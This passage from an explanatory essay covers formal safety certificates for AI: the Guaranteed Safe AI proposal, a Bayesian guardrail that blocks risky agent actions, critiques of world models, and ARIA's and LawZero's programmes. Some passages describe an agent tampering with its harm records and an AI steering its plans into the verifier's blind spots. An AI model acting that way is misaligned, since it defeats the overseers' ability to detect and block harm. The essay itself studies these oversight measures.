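The CaMeL paper likewise says that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved", and CaMeL's second model can still be fooled by any of them. Choudhary and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, also allowed for this in October 2026. They trust the software around the model but don't assume the model decides correctly when it reads untrusted content.

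## The proposal to certify AI systems against a model of the world

CaMeL's certificate limits the tool calls that outside text can cause, but it doesn't cover what happens after a permitted call. If an agent places an approved order with a DNA synthesis laboratory, whether anyone is harmed depends on biology and on the customer. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose certifying such consequences too. They argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in very capable systems, because testers miss failures and conditions change after release. For example, people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

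A guaranteed safe AI system, in their definition, comes with a guarantee built from three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier is a procedure that proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

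The certificate then has the usual conditional form:

*If the world behaves as the model allows, the probability of violating the specification is at most p.*

The world model serves as the disturbance model and also describes the plant. The thermostat's certificate needed only a model of one room and a limit on outside disturbances. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, so a certificate that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would need a model of what people do with its advice.

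### Grades of model and proof

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against models that scientists have written |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
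| 4 | Models with a proof that they agree with the basic laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the proof holds in every possible world |

CaMeL's treatment of outside text resembles level 5 because its guarantee holds for any text. One system can mix levels, for instance by combining a rigorous model of its sensors with a weaker model of its users.

A separate scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Ordinary testing and automated attacks are at the lower levels. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong, and they require at least a known limit on how much the verifier has left unchecked. The two scales are independent, so a developer could have a flawless proof about a level 1 simulator, and the certificate would be no more trustworthy than that simulator.

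Specifications have their own scale. They are hard to write for open-ended tasks because "harm" is vague, and a measurable substitute may stop tracking real harm once an AI optimises for the substitute.

### Allowing for errors in the model

Nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person with an uncertainty set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. A set that is too small leaves out some real users. But if the set contains everything a person could do, it includes someone who uses a harmless answer for a harmful purpose, so no useful chatbot could get a certificate.

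The proposal also includes sound abstraction, which replaces a detailed model with a coarser one that omits no possibility. For example, the plant from the first section follows x(next) = 0.8x + w, with |w| at most 1. A coarse model could record only whether |x| is "normal" (at most 5) or "high" (above 5). A normal state always leads to a normal state, while a high state can lead to either. A model with just these three transitions is sound, and it is enough to prove that a plant that starts normal stays normal. With the heater, where w = 0.3x, a state of 5 leads to 5.5. The proof no longer applies because the real plant can now go from normal to high, a transition missing from the coarse model.

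Level 4 requires a proof that the coarse model is a sound abstraction of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even this would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

Some error will remain, and they give a simple formula for it. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

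(1 − ε)ⁿ

For an ε of 1 in 1,000, this is 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000 steps. Using the formula adds the assumption that ε is trustworthy. An AI that searches for plans the verifier will approve could make ε larger, because its search may lead to situations in which the model is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor that checks the world model's predictions against observations and hands control to a backup system when they disagree. In their driving example, the backup has to meet a shorter specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings, so it may still work when the main model is wrong. A certificate could also expire after a fixed period unless the verifier renews it.

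### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turn the idea of keeping several world models, which they call theories, into a rule for blocking actions. They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote could miss a danger that only this member foresees, but the most pessimistic forecast on the committee is never below the true risk. Since listening to every pessimist would stop almost everything, the rule ignores theories that the evidence has made implausible:

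1. Give each theory a starting weight (its prior probability), so that the weights add up to 1.
2. After each observation, multiply each theory's weight by the probability it gave to that observation, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Keep each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier theories.
4. Block an action if any remaining theory puts its probability of harm above a chosen limit.

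The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every action at every time is no higher than the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max P(harm | theory i), over all remaining theories i

This holds if α < δ × P(true), where P(true) is the starting weight of the true theory.

The proof uses Ville's inequality, as the betting monitors do. If the data come from the true theory, the reciprocal of that theory's weight is a supermartingale, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. The true theory's weight therefore never falls below δ × P(true), with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Because δ × P(true) is more than α, step 3 then always keeps the true theory.

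Suppose an agent wants to run a script that deletes old log files. Under theory A, which starts with a weight of 90 per cent, the script never deletes anything else. Under theory B, which starts with 10 per cent, it also deletes customer data in half of all runs. For a δ of 5 per cent, α must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so we set it to 0.004. We then test the script on copies of the data, and nothing goes wrong.

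| Clean test runs | Weight of theory B | Average predicted risk | Highest risk among remaining theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.37% | 0.68% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.69% | 0.34% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 0.17% | 0% |

With a limit of 1 per cent, a guardrail that averages the two forecasts would approve the script after three clean runs. The cautious rule requires five, because it drops theory B only after the fifth. If B is true, the script has a 12.5 per cent chance of passing three tests by luck but only a 3.1 per cent chance of passing five, which is within the 5 per cent we accepted.

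The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list. Suppose the script is harmless on copies but always deletes customer data on the live system, and call this theory C. If nobody has listed C, the rule approves the script after five clean runs, and the agent destroys the data. The tests couldn't reveal the mistake, because A and C predict the same results on copies. If C is on the list with a weight of 1 per cent, the rule never approves the script, even if A is true, because tests on copies can't lower C's weight relative to A's. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution as an open problem and suggest that demonstrations of harmless behaviour by a human mentor might help.

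A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it requires a smaller α. With a million equally weighted theories and a δ of 5 per cent, α must be below 1 in 20 million, so the rule drops a theory only when the evidence against it is overwhelming.

They tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The average payout of each arm depended on a hidden pattern of ten yes-or-no values, which gave 1,024 equally likely theories. The agent preferred arms with high payouts, but any payout above a threshold made the machine explode. With a small α, the agent rarely caused an explosion, but it earned little because the guardrail blocked almost every arm. With a middling α, the rule did about as well as averaging the forecasts. For this machine, the theorem requires an α below about 0.00005 for a δ of 5 per cent, and it guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001.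 The values of α that gave a good balance between safety and earnings were probably outside the range that the theorem covers.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory often let the agent die when the risk limit was 10 per cent per action, because 25 actions at that limit carry a combined risk of 93 per cent.

An agent might also tamper with the record of harm. The theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" make the same predictions as long as the record is accurate, so the evidence can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, the rule will probably keep both theories, and can then block the first act of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm. But if tampering succeeds, the evidence would then favour the wrong theory.

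In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the weights, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to make sure the agent hasn't learned to exploit the network's errors.

### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes only a fifth of the risk to software.

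He also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. To predict whether a new virus is dangerous, he says, one would have to simulate it in a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data about its starting state, and Google researchers' map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. For misinformation, a developer wouldn't know whose minds to model, because a user can send a chatbot's answer to anyone. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that certifying DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

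One reader replied to Dickson that the proposal is narrower than he suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list without simulating a body, though it would not protect against a pathogen missing from the list. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson's objection applies fully to that example.

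Agustín Martínez Suñé, now the science and technology lead of a British programme based on these ideas, objected that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. This answers Dickson's complaint that its supporters promise certainty, but not his complaint about models, because a wrong model makes a limit of 1 per cent as unreliable as a limit of zero.

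Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This inference is doubtful, because an AI needs only one plan that works, while a certificate must cover everything that could go wrong. The AI's own model may also be impossible to inspect. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them.

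Conservative models are the main remaining hope, since they only have to include what really happens, not predict it. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In the discussion below her post, one critic asked how anyone would construct such a model of human psychology. Another comment called the idea of useful conservative models "risible" and added that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The point about monitoring would be fair if the guarantee were unconditional. The quadrotor also had a certificate, but only monitoring kept it from hitting the floor when the fan came on.

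The critics' case is weakest where people have built the whole environment, as with software, computer chips and locked machines. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* points out that even there, a proof shows that a program meets its specification, not that the specification matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues mention verified systems that attackers broke into by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accordingly judges formal evidence partly by how well the verified model matches the system that engineers built.

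### Safeguarded AI and verified software

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed and first directed. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI act only if its actions came with a proof of safety. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams began work on applications. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as examples and states that success will depend on showing that the gatekeeper works in a safety-critical domain.

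In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the Safeguarded AI programme. General-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped a second round of projects on physical systems because, according to its *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

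Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now concentrates on tools that help AI agents write proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight security projects. The change moves the programme towards systems that are much easier to model, though neither Dalrymple nor Ammann attributes it to difficulties with world models.

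One team still working on physical systems has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing applications with industrial partners. For later projects that control physical systems, Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with one certificate covering all three.

Bengio is pursuing the guardrail separately at LawZero, an organisation he launched in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes LawZero's planned system as an AI that judges other models and can block them but doesn't act on its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the safety of such a system. The objections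 it discusses include performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the outcome it is meant to predict.

The clearest results on real systems come from software. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on several real systems, including a helicopter that carries a crew. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Proofs like these mainly need a world model that describes how a processor executes instructions, and they can cover every possible input. The helicopter's verified software made it harder to hack but did not guarantee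 that it would fly safely in gusts of wind.
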